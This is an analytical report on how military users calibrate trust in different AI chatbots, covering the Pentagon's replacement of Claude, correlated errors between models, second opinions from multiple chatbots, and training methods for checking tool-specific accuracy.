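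In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who expected the AI to be accurate let it answer more often. For someone who would otherwise hand the first item of a new task to the AI half the time, the published estimates imply that ending the previous task with 10 more points of confidence would raise that chance by only one or two percentage points, and 40 more points would raise it by about 5 to 7. An effect this small would be hard to notice in one person, though it could add up across two million users.

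In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. A random price decided whether each bid succeeded, and successful bidders paid that price rather than their bid, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the chance was worth to them.

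Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had multiplied the reward by the success rate they had seen, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. They may have bid less because they disliked risk or doubted their ability to write instructions for the tool. But the drop from one error to five was 6 cents instead of 20, which is consistent with the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

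Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, which conflicts with Dreyfuss and Raux's results. One possible reason is that Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary of the tool's record before they bid, so nobody had to judge its ability from one embarrassing failure. Another is that people's ratings of AI differ from their behavior. The same participants' stated expectations of AI fell slightly more after errors on simple diagrams, although this difference was only just significant.

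These experiments measured whether people used an AI system at all, but none measured how closely people checked its work. The officer most often has to decide how closely to check. If Grok's mistakes led the officer to check Gemini's answers twice as often but use Gemini just as much, a count of Gemini's users or prompts would not show the change.

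## What happened when Pentagon users had to replace Claude?

In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Anthropic's Claude within six months. This is the best-documented case of military users moving from one language model to others, but the only public evidence of their reactions is press accounts, mostly from anonymous sources. Nobody has published figures on how accurate these users expected each model to be, or how closely they checked its answers.

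Few of these users were in the position of the officer on GenAI.mil. The department had planned to offer Claude there, but its dispute with Anthropic derailed the plan, according to DefenseScoop. Claude was most important on the classified networks, where for a long time it was the only language model publicly known to be running. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described it as more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software and summarized information, and it had no connection to weapons.

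### The dispute

On February 26, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to allow all lawful uses of Claude and kept its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth argued that a vendor's restrictions could compromise military operations. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on March 3, and on March 6 the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

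Two courts have since disagreed about this. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal district judge in California, called the designation "illegal and baseless" and blocked it. Her ruling still let the Pentagon stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a separate law. The majority found that designation reasonable and rejected Anthropic's claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for its views (Reuters, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, Morse argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

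The dispute was about what the department could do with Claude, so a user who took the "supply-chain risk" label to mean that Claude's answers were often wrong would have misread it. Users also couldn't assume that the next vendor would set no limits. Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, then added surveillance guardrails like Anthropic's after a backlash.

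### What users said about losing Claude

Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors told Reuters in March that they considered Claude superior to the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up, according to a report carried by Air Force Times. One IT contractor said that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query.

The complaint about Grok is one person's impression, with no count of queries and no sign that anyone tested Claude the same way. Even if Grok was less consistent, it was not necessarily less accurate.

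Claude may well have been better at this work, but people on the classified networks had had little chance to use other models there. Many were probably comparing a tool they knew well with ones they had used only elsewhere, or not at all. They also stood to lose work they had already done. Developers had built agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) to sift through large amounts of data. Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, included prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code.

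This makes the delays hard to interpret. A Pentagon technologist said that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay because a settlement seemed likely before the deadline. Neither reason has much to do with accuracy. Someone who thought ChatGPT was as accurate as Claude could still resent having to rebuild months of work.

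According to one official, some staff went back to working by hand, using programs such as Microsoft Excel for jobs that Claude had done, including searches of large datasets. This would be underreliance if they avoided a good AI tool because it wasn't Claude, but they may have had no approved replacement yet. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic products used for operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

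The IT contractor said career IT staff hated the order because "they had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI." The contractor seems to have feared that operators would lose this comfort without Claude. If that fear was right, operators had learned to trust Claude in particular more than AI in general. That would be reasonable if they had checked only Claude's work, but Reuters did not report what operators thought of the other models.

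### A different favorite by September

Six months later, Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, described the transition very differently. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported that he said the move was about 90 percent complete on September 10, eight days after the 180-day limit. Maven had switched months earlier. Michael said its users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both.

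The replacements may have improved, or users may have adjusted to them. But the two accounts also come from people with different interests. The contractors and staff who spoke to Reuters in March had work to lose, while Michael, who gave no accuracy figures, had led the negotiations with Anthropic and was defending the department's decision. Because Maven's users had stopped using Claude months before, they were probably comparing a new ChatGPT with their memory of an older Claude.

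Another official quoted by Vincent pays for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed the government tools, which couldn't connect to other software or work inside an email inbox. The same Claude model might have saved far less time behind GenAI.mil's interface, so a colleague who heard only the two times could easily make the mistake of attributing the whole difference to Claude being a better model than Gemini.

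### Checking for the old model's mistakes

Kahn studies automation bias, people's tendency to hand too much over to machines. She told Scientific American that she worried about "a slightly heightened risk" of it early in the transition, when people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The magazine added that power users would be the most exposed, as they had built the most customized workflows and knew Claude's weaknesses best.

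Experience could become a disadvantage, as a made-up example shows. An analyst receives 100 summaries, each containing one date and one place name, and has time to check half of these 200 items. After months with Claude, the analyst has learned that it gets dates wrong more often than names, so the analyst checks every date. A new colleague, who doesn't know this, checks half the items at random.

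| | Claude | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dates | 8 | 2 |
| Wrong place names | 2 | 8 |
| Errors the experienced analyst misses | 2 | 8 |
| Errors the new colleague misses, on average | 5 | 5 |

Both models make ten errors, so the analyst would be right to trust the new model's overall accuracy as much as the old one's. But the analyst misses four times as many errors after the switch, and does worse than the new colleague, because the analyst's knowledge of where to look for errors is out of date.

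Real models probably differ less neatly. They often make the same mistakes, so some of what users learned from using Claude should still help. Nobody has published a comparison of the errors that Claude and its replacements made on the classified networks. Kahn spoke in early March, when the replacement had barely begun, and no later report appears to document the kind of missed error she had in mind.

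Users' reluctance to switch may have protected them, because someone who thinks the new model is inferior will probably check it more closely, at least at first. The risk of users carrying over their trust in Claude may have been greater on Maven, where the platform stayed the same and only the model behind it changed. Someone who mostly thinks of the tool as "Maven" has less reason to start checking again than someone who has to open a different chatbot.

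### The test with 25 heavy users

The department began testing possible replacements in early March. The main public account is a Bloomberg story from May, which The Star published as *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic*. It relies on one unnamed senior official for its description of the test. The department recruited 25 "power users" (people who already used its AI tools heavily) from five theater commands, the headquarters that run operations in different regions. They tried models from OpenAI, Google and possibly other vendors on a platform separate from Maven to find out which best supported military operations.

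The official said early results showed that the models responded differently to the same prompts, and that varying the prompts from model to model helped users get the best out of each. The official also said that although some users had expected to prefer Anthropic, they objected less to trying other models than the Pentagon had feared. The official declined to share metrics or interim rankings but said the Pentagon might publish the final evaluation. It does not appear to have done so.

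The result about prompts isn't quantified, but it may explain some early complaints about the replacements. A user who has spent months refining a prompt for Claude may get a poor answer when they paste it into ChatGPT, and blame ChatGPT rather than the prompt. A fair comparison would give users time to adapt their prompts before they judged the new model.

The mild resistance is harder to interpret. Heavy users of AI may be unusually willing to try new models. They also knew their leaders had decided to drop Claude, and one official had told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this." Users who didn't object to a new model may have trusted it, or they may have been following orders.

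At best, a test like this can show which model people prefer. Preferences matter because people will avoid a tool they dislike, and the official thought different models might suit different situations. But a test with 25 people can detect only strong preferences. If each person had to choose between two models and had no real preference, a split of 15 to 10 or wider would occur about 42 percent of the time. At least 18 would have to choose the same model for the result to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

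Even if every user preferred the same model, that would not show whether their trust matched each model's accuracy. They might prefer a model because it answers faster or writes more clearly, and trust it too much for the same reason.

### What would have made it a test of trust transfer

With the same users and models, the department could have measured trust transfer by adding four things:

- **Known answers.** Subject experts would write perhaps 100 questions for each kind of task and run them through every model, in the tool that staff would actually use. This would give each model's accuracy by task.
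- **Expectations.** Before trying a new model, users would estimate how many of those answers it would get right, and how many Claude would. They would estimate again after a week and after a month.
- **Different experiences of the first model.** The department would randomly choose half the users to see one model do well on a task and let the other half see it do badly. Everyone would then estimate the accuracy of a second model they hadn't used. Without this step, the results could simply show that some people trust all software more than others do.
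- **Checking.** The software would record whether users accepted, checked or rejected each answer. In an exercise, not a live operation, the department would also plant some errors typical of Claude and some typical of the replacement. If longtime Claude users caught more of the first kind, and newcomers did not, that would support Kahn's warning.

Suppose users who saw the first model do badly rated it 20 points lower than other users did, and rated the second model 8 points lower. Forty percent of the difference would have carried over to the second model. Whether that was a mistake would depend on how accurate the second model was. If the users with the bad experience expected it to be right 80 percent of the time and the others expected 88 percent, the bad experience made the first group's estimate less accurate if the true figure was 90 percent, but more accurate if it was 80 percent.

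Twenty-five users would be too few to test this. If the department split them into two groups, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, but the effects in Ross's experiment with paired aids were only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect that small would take about 500 people. Five theater commands might struggle to provide that many, but GenAI.mil has far more users.

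## Can a second chatbot check the first?

Staff on GenAI.mil can also put the same question to all three tools and compare the answers, getting the three opinions Lopez described. Industry analyst Roger Entner went further in ClearanceJobs, suggesting that a "Council of Models" that made joint decisions would be better than relying on one model.

Comparing two chatbots' answers helps only when the chatbots make different mistakes. If Gemini and ChatGPT Mil both cite paragraph 4-2 when the rule is in paragraph 4-7, an officer sees two matching answers and feels less need to look up the rule than after asking only one chatbot.

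### How much two matching answers prove

Suppose two tools each answer 90 of 100 questions correctly and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. If a mistake by one tool makes a mistake by the other no more likely, both will be wrong on 10 percent of 10 percent of the questions, or 1 in 100. If each tool instead errs on half of the questions the other gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5 in 100.

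| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both tools right | 81 | 85 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.6 | 3 |
| Different answers | 18.4 | 12 |
| Share of matching answers that are wrong | 0.6 of 81.6, or 0.7% | 3 of 88, or 3.4% |

With these illustrative numbers, shared errors make a matching answer nearly five times as likely to be wrong, but it is still more likely to be right than one tool's answer alone, which is wrong 10 percent of the time.

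The share of matching answers that are wrong also depends on the 60 percent figure. If the tools always gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, 5.6 percent of matching answers would be wrong. That could happen if both searched the same superseded edition of a regulation. When both answer from memory and are wrong, their answers might match well under 60 percent of the time, because a question about a paragraph number has many more possible wrong answers than a multiple-choice question.

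*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) applies a similar calculation to groups of models, using their accuracy, the correlation between their errors and how often they share a misconception. It finds that combining models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. Combining them cannot remove the "shared-error floor", the questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. In the example with shared errors, the floor is 3 questions in 100, and comparing the two tools' answers cannot identify them.

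### How often models make the same mistakes

Two studies measured how often a pair of models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong:

| Study | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, first test | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, second test | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
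| *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* | GPT-4.1 paired with each of three Claude models | 46 | 50–71% | 27–38% |

The last row is weak evidence because each pair had only 12 to 15 joint errors. The first two rows are averages over a wide range of models, some far weaker than any on GenAI.mil.

Choosing tools from different companies gives limited protection against shared mistakes. In the first test, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They grouped 130 models by accuracy, compared only those from different developers, and subtracted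 the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often models fail on the same question, which the table doesn't show. They tested newer models from three vendors (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5). Each model judged which of two responses was better in 400 pairs, and each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. When one model erred, another also erred 64 percent of the time, 7.7 times as often as if their errors were independent. Among three Gemini models, the figure was 53 percent. The "half" in the worked example is therefore realistic, and may be low for leading models.

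Hossain and colleagues express this overlap as an equivalent number of independent models. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)r). The three vendors' models had an average error correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent models. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3 percent of the time, hardly better than the best of them alone.

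Some of the overlap may come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong on a question, every good model will appear to fail it. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports that a few of its questions looked ambiguous or mislabeled. Picking the better of two responses is also quite different from finding a paragraph in a regulation.

Legal questions are closer to the officer's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The vote may have done worse partly because it gave weak and strong models equal weight. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

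Planners and intelligence analysts may also ask chatbots for forecasts. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because any two forecasters who think an event likely will err in the same direction if it doesn't happen. The comparison with people is rough because the human figures come from another study. Still, three similar forecasts from three chatbots give an analyst little more reason for confidence than one.

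### Asking a chatbot to judge an answer

The officer might paste Gemini's answer into a second tool and ask whether it is right, instead of asking that tool the same question. This can work badly for the same reason, because a model that shares the first one's misconception will confirm the wrong answer.

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 percent of the time and a large Llama model 67 percent. But the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41.

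Asking the same tool again is no safer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, students asked GPT-4.1 graduate-level science questions 50 times each. Even when at least 80 percent of its replies to a question matched, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The error rate should be much lower for ordinary office work, because these questions were very hard. An officer who asks a question on both GenAI.mil and the Army's Ask Sage workspace could be asking the same Gemini model twice without noticing.

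*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested what makes a model change its answer. It collected eight answers to each medical question, apparently all from one model. On three tests, between 13 and 22 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. Telling the model to play devil's advocate reversed none of 746 unanimous answers. When the software also found documents containing evidence against the answer, the model reversed 14 to 27 percent of its wrong unanimous answers and only 3 to 6 percent of its right ones.

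Asking the tool "Are you sure?" is therefore a poor check, and giving it the relevant regulation is a better one. But at least 73 percent of the wrong answers stayed wrong even after the contrary evidence was presented, so the officer still has to read the paragraph.

### What people do with several opinions

People tend to follow advisers who agree, even when agreement doesn't make them more likely to be right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI system that showed separate results from different types of input. The researchers kept its final advice 75 percent accurate whether or not those results matched, but participants still followed the advice more when the results matched.

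In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers, or from three with a more human style. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet again. They first answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70 percent of the time, and GPT-4o wrote its explanations.

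Three advisers improved accuracy on two of the three tasks, from about 71 to 74 percent on the income task and from 64 to 68 percent on the dating task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one adviser on any task. When the five split three to two, their advice didn't measurably help, and some participants wrote that the disagreement confused them.

People were much more likely to follow the panel when it was unanimous, whether it was right or wrong. On the income task, people whose first answer was wrong switched to the panel's right answer 90 percent of the time when all three advisers agreed, and 46 percent when one dissented. People whose first answer was right kept it against a wrong panel 21 percent of the time when the panel was unanimous, and 60 percent when it was split. The pattern was weaker on the other tasks. An officer who knows a regulation well could similarly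 drop a correct answer because three chatbots contradict it.

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible in this experiment because the researchers had chosen advisers whose predictions varied. Leading chatbots seem to share more of their errors, so the officer would have less reason to follow them when they agree.

*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) found that a second opinion mostly made people more skeptical of an AI model's advice. Participants judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from a model that was right on 15 of 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, those who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the model's wrong answers but also rejected more of its right ones. Their accuracy did not change significantly. A second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second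 opinion to a person or to another AI. Accuracy fell in two of its four groups with second opinions.

These second opinions were often poor, which limits what we can conclude about two strong chatbots. They all came from human workers, even those labeled as AI. One set agreed with the AI on only 30 percent of the reviews, and since the AI was right on 75 percent, those workers could have been right on 55 percent at most. Participants also hurried. The typical person in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds, far too little time to read 20 reviews of almost 300 words each. They were mostly weighing one piece of advice against another, as a busy officer may also end up doing.

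In that experiment, agreement between the two opinions did not make people rely on the AI more, which seems to conflict with the other two studies. One possible reason is that participants saw frequent disagreements, even from the workers who agreed most often, and became warier of the AI in general.

### Whether disagreement leads to checking

Lu and colleagues found some evidence that people think longer when a second opinion conflicts with the AI's answer. Participants whose second opinions often contradicted the AI took more time than those whose second opinions usually matched it. But they became less willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the extra time did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

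A third experiment let 336 people choose when to request a second opinion. Among those who requested at least one, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, overreliance fell and underreliance did not rise. This is promising, but people who ask for a second opinion may be more careful to begin with.

These participants had no favorite among named tools and couldn't look up the answer in a regulation. The experiments therefore can't show whether the officer would check the regulation when the chatbots disagreed or side with Gemini, the tool they have used longest. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants more often kept their own first answer when the panel was split, which suggests that people feel free to keep their existing beliefs when sources disagree.

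In the worked example with shared errors, the tools disagree on 12 questions. Gemini is right on 5 of these, ChatGPT on 5 and neither on 2. An officer who always sides with Gemini ends up with the same answers Gemini would have given alone, including all 10 errors. The officer has spent time getting a second opinion without using it, and probably feels more confident about the 88 matching answers, 3 of which are wrong.

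The officer also has to notice the disagreement. Participants in these experiments compared one-word answers, while a chatbot may write a page. Two pages can agree in substance but give different deadlines, or use different wording and be equally correct. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) studied readers faced with several inconsistent AI answers, which can all come from a single model. A conflict between Gemini and Grok may likewise be chance variation, so it is a good reason to check the question but not to conclude that one tool is better.

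### Which questions to check

Comparison is most useful for deciding where to spend limited checking time. In the example, checking the 12 questions on which the tools disagree would catch 7 of Gemini's 10 errors. Checking 12 of its answers at random would catch about 1. With the costs used earlier, 5 minutes for a check and 60 for a missed error, the choices compare as follows:

| Method for 100 questions | Checks | Errors missed | Time lost |
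|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything from one tool | 0 | 10 | 600 minutes |
| Check everything from one tool | 100 | 0 | 500 minutes |
| Ask both and check only disagreements | 12 | 3 | 240 minutes, plus time to ask and compare |

Using a second tool is quicker than checking every answer against the source only if asking it and comparing the answers takes less than 2.6 minutes per question. Comparing two paragraph numbers takes seconds, but comparing two long policy summaries could easily take longer than reading the source. If either tool refuses to answer, no comparison is possible.

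If each missed error wastes ten hours, the three shared errors alone waste 1,800 minutes, so the officer should check every answer, even when the tools agree.

Chatbots sometimes disagree on questions that no document settles, such as an adversary's intentions. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, told ClearanceJobs that differences between models can expose assumptions that people should examine, and that the military's red teams and competing assessments already provide a foundation for this. An analyst could ask each tool what evidence its conclusion depends on and then examine that evidence. This can help even if none of the tools is right, but comparing them won't reveal an assumption they all share.

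## Can training keep trust specific to each tool?

Most AI training for defense staff treats chatbots as one kind of tool. Nobody appears to have tested whether a course can teach people to trust each chatbot separately. Studies of related problems suggest that such a course could help, but that one short lesson can't show staff how often each tool is wrong.

### The training staff get now

When GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, the Department of War offered free training to "build confidence in using AI." About a week later, users quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025), most of them unnamed, said they had received no formal training or comprehensive guide and had only been told not to upload personal data. Both accounts may be true, because the site had a training page but users had to find it themselves. One senior enlisted leader in the Air Force refused to use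 the platform until someone told him which workflows it was for.

By March 2026, 1.2 million people had used GenAI.mil and 26,000, about 2 percent of that number, had completed AI training, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*. Later sessions were fully booked, so more people wanted training than could get it. Lopez reported that the department has offered live and on-demand courses for each tool since the launch of ChatGPT Mil and Grok, but did not say whether any course compares the tools.

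The Marine Corps requires more than the department does. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026) requires every Marine to take an online course of about 45 minutes by December 31, 2026. The order emphasizes awareness over technical expertise and does not mention differences between tools. Marines who take the course on a personal device can do the practical exercise with a commercial chatbot, because GenAI.mil works only on computers that read their military ID cards. A Marine could therefore practice on the public version of ChatGPT and then use Gemini at work.

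Longer courses also focus on what tools have in common. In National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026), officials said they leave AI training to the states. One popular instructor, Lt. Col. Kelly Ihme, demonstrates with ChatGPT and Gemini and teaches that the same strategies apply to other systems. *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters* (Hauck, 2026) describes a 48-hour elective in which 130 students learned how language models work and then built their own AI agents. An instructor compared this to making slides, a skill that works in any program.

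The instructors are right that skills such as writing a clear request carry over from one tool to another. But someone can know how to use several tools without knowing which are reliable, just as they can make slides in any program without knowing which one will lose their work.

Congress has required some AI training, but not on keeping trust specific to each tool. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515* (2025) gives the department until December 18, 2026, to add AI to its mandatory cybersecurity training. The law covers only the "unique cybersecurity challenges" of AI, so a course could comply without mentioning that AI can give wrong answers. In February, the U.S. Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026) cut this training to once every five years. Unless the Army changes the schedule again, a soldier who took the course this fall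 might not see the revised version until 2031.

A senior official said in November that AI would become a fundamental training requirement for every role in the department's cybersecurity workforce of about 240,000, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). The requirement probably won't cover our logistics officer.

### Comparing two tools on the same task

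Contrast practice is one way to teach the differences between tools. Trainees give the same task to two tools, predict whether each answer is right, and then see the correct answer. The instructor mixes the order of tools and tasks, so nobody sees all of one tool's answers before starting on the other's.

The case for mixing comes from research on how people learn categories. For *Learning Concepts and Categories* (2008), Kornell and Bjork showed people landscapes by 12 painters, six by each. They showed some painters' works in a row and mixed the others'. When participants later had to identify the painters of unfamiliar landscapes, they did better with those whose works they had seen mixed. The usual explanation is that switching between painters draws attention to their differences, rather than to the similarities people notice in a run of works by one painter.

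GenAI.mil users have had the opposite experience, because they started with Gemini alone.

In *Similarity Matters* (2019), a review of many such experiments, Brunmair and Richter found that mixing categories helped moderately on average and more for paintings, but people learned words better when the categories were grouped. Mixing helped more when the categories resembled one another, which is encouraging for training with chatbots, whose answers look much alike.

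Applying the findings about painters to chatbots is still an inference. A painter's style is visible in every picture, but a chatbot's invented paragraph number looks like a real one. Trainees also have to learn how often and on which tasks each tool fails, which is harder than learning to recognize its work. Contrast practice will probably help most when the tools differ visibly, such as in whether they quote the regulation or admit that they found nothing.

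Most of Kornell and Bjork's participants believed they had learned at least as much from grouping as from mixing. A service that chose courses by trainee preference could therefore pick the worse one. Written predictions help here because they leave a record. An officer who predicted that Grok would get nine answers right and then saw it get six can't easily remember having doubted it all along.

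### Showing people how each tool fails

A course can also show trainees a tool's typical mistakes before they encounter them at work. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. They warned some of the 24 participants that the aid could be wrong, and let others experience wrong diagnoses during training. The second group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly. With so few participants, the experiment is better evidence that this training increases checking than that it prevents accidents.

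More recent studies have taught people where an AI system fails. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), Cabrera, Perer and Hong told participants how well an AI performed on particular kinds of cases. The 225 participants had to identify birds, satellite images or fake reviews. The descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people notice the AI's failures and making them rely on it more where it was strong.

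*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes training that used practice examples and short rules about when to rely on an AI. The training raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when people looked for traffic lights in road images, but it did not clearly help when they answered questions with ChatGPT's help. The second task is closer to the officer's work, so similar training may not help the officer.

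All three studies taught people about one system at a time, so none tested whether learning about one tool's failures changes trust in another. A demonstration of Grok's worst mistakes could lower trust in Gemini too, through the pull-down effect. It could also make Grok look worse than it is, because some trainees who see five wrong answers out of ten may conclude that it fails half the time. An instructor can reduce both risks by naming the tool each time, giving its actual error rate if anyone has measured it, and showing another tool answering the same question correctly.

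Early users of GenAI.mil could have benefited from such a lesson. A defense official told DefenseScoop that Gemini appeared to draw on saved web content by default, which the official called "catastrophic for accuracy." Users could turn this off, but the official said the average user wouldn't know to look for the setting. An instructor could ask Gemini about a regulation with the setting on and then off, and have trainees compare both answers with the current edition. This would take ten minutes and teach trainees something about Gemini that they could not learn from using another chatbot. The department may have changed the setting since December 2025, so the instructor would have to check first.

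### How many answers staff need to check

Practice and demonstrations can teach people what kinds of mistakes to expect. To learn how often a tool is wrong, staff have to count.

Suppose Tool A is right 95 percent of the time on a task and Tool B 85 percent. A standard statistical test has an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference if staff check about 140 answers from each tool. At five minutes a check, that takes more than 23 hours for two tools and 35 hours for three. Giving both tools the same questions can reduce the number of checks. If B also misses half the questions that A misses, about 115 questions are enough.

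Smaller samples still provide some evidence. The table assumes that the tools' errors are independent:

| Answers checked per tool | Better tool has fewer errors | Tie | Worse tool has fewer errors | Time for two tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 25% | 11% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 | 79% | 13% | 8% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 50 | 94% | 3% | 3% | 8 hours 20 minutes |

Even if trainees spent the Marine Corps' entire 45-minute course on five-minute checks, they could complete only nine and would often finish with the two tools tied or ranked in the wrong order.

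However, the officer doesn't have to rank the tools, only to judge whether each tool's error rate is above about 8 percent. Above that rate, checking every answer is worthwhile under the costs used earlier. One rule is to check 50 answers and keep checking everything if five or more are wrong. With this rule, the officer would keep checking a 95 percent accurate tool unnecessarily about 10 percent of the time, and would wrongly stop checking everything from an 85 percent accurate tool about 11 percent of the time.

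Fifty checks are too many for one lesson, but a section can do them over a few months of ordinary work. Staff can keep a record with a row for each tool and task, noting the date, the model if they know it, the number of answers checked and the number wrong. A colleague who says "Grok is terrible" can then look up whether it got 3 answers wrong out of 50 or 3 out of 5.

The count is useful only if staff choose fairly which answers to check. Every tool will seem worse than it is if they record only the answers that looked suspicious, and better if they mark answers correct after a glance. They could decide beforehand to check every tenth answer against the source, however good it looks. They can also record results from tasks that require a full check anyway, which takes almost no extra work.

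Too many categories would make the record useless. Three tools and three tasks make nine combinations, and 50 checks of each would take 37.5 hours. A section should start with the one or two routine tasks where its staff are unsure whether to check everything.

We have little evidence that such records improve decisions. In the drone experiment Shaw reported, information about each drone's accuracy changed students' ratings more than their performance. A record may need an accompanying instruction, such as "check every paragraph number from Tool B," to change what people do.

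### An exercise for a staff section

A logistics section of ten people, for example, might use three tools. Before the lesson, the instructor collects 120 questions from old transportation requests, choosing questions for which the section knows the governing paragraph, and gives each person a different 12. The instructor has put each question to two of the tools, choosing the pairs so that each trainee sees eight answers from each tool, in mixed order. For each answer, the trainee predicts whether it is right, says whether they would send it without checking, and then sees the correct paragraph.

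One trainee's results might look like this:

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers seen | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Answers the trainee expected to be right | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Answers that were right | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers the trainee would have sent | 0 | 2 | 1 |

This trainee expected the same of every tool and would have sent all three of the wrong answers. Eight answers per tool are too few for the trainee to conclude that B is the worst. Even if all three tools were 95 percent accurate, at least one would get two or more of its eight answers wrong about one time in six.

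The section then adds up everyone's results, which gives 80 answers per tool. Suppose A got 4 wrong, B 12 and C 6. B's true error rate is probably between 9 and 24 percent, so the section should check everything B writes. A's could be from 2 to 12 percent and C's from 4 to 15, so it isn't yet clear whether either needs full checking. The section could check a sample of A's and C's answers at work until it has more results.

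Pooling works only because each trainee had different questions. If all ten had worked on the same 12, the pooled results would cover only 12 questions.

Judging 24 answers at a minute each takes less than half an hour if the correct answers are prepared in advance. The instructor spends much longer collecting questions, running them through the tools and marking the answers, but can reuse the questions.

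### Lessons that go out of date

Such lessons take time, and the department has been trying to cut mandatory training. A memorandum from Hegseth dated September 30, 2025, ordered fewer training requirements, and the Army reduced its cybersecurity course because of it. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Marine Corps Common Military Training Requirements* (2026) cites the same memorandum.

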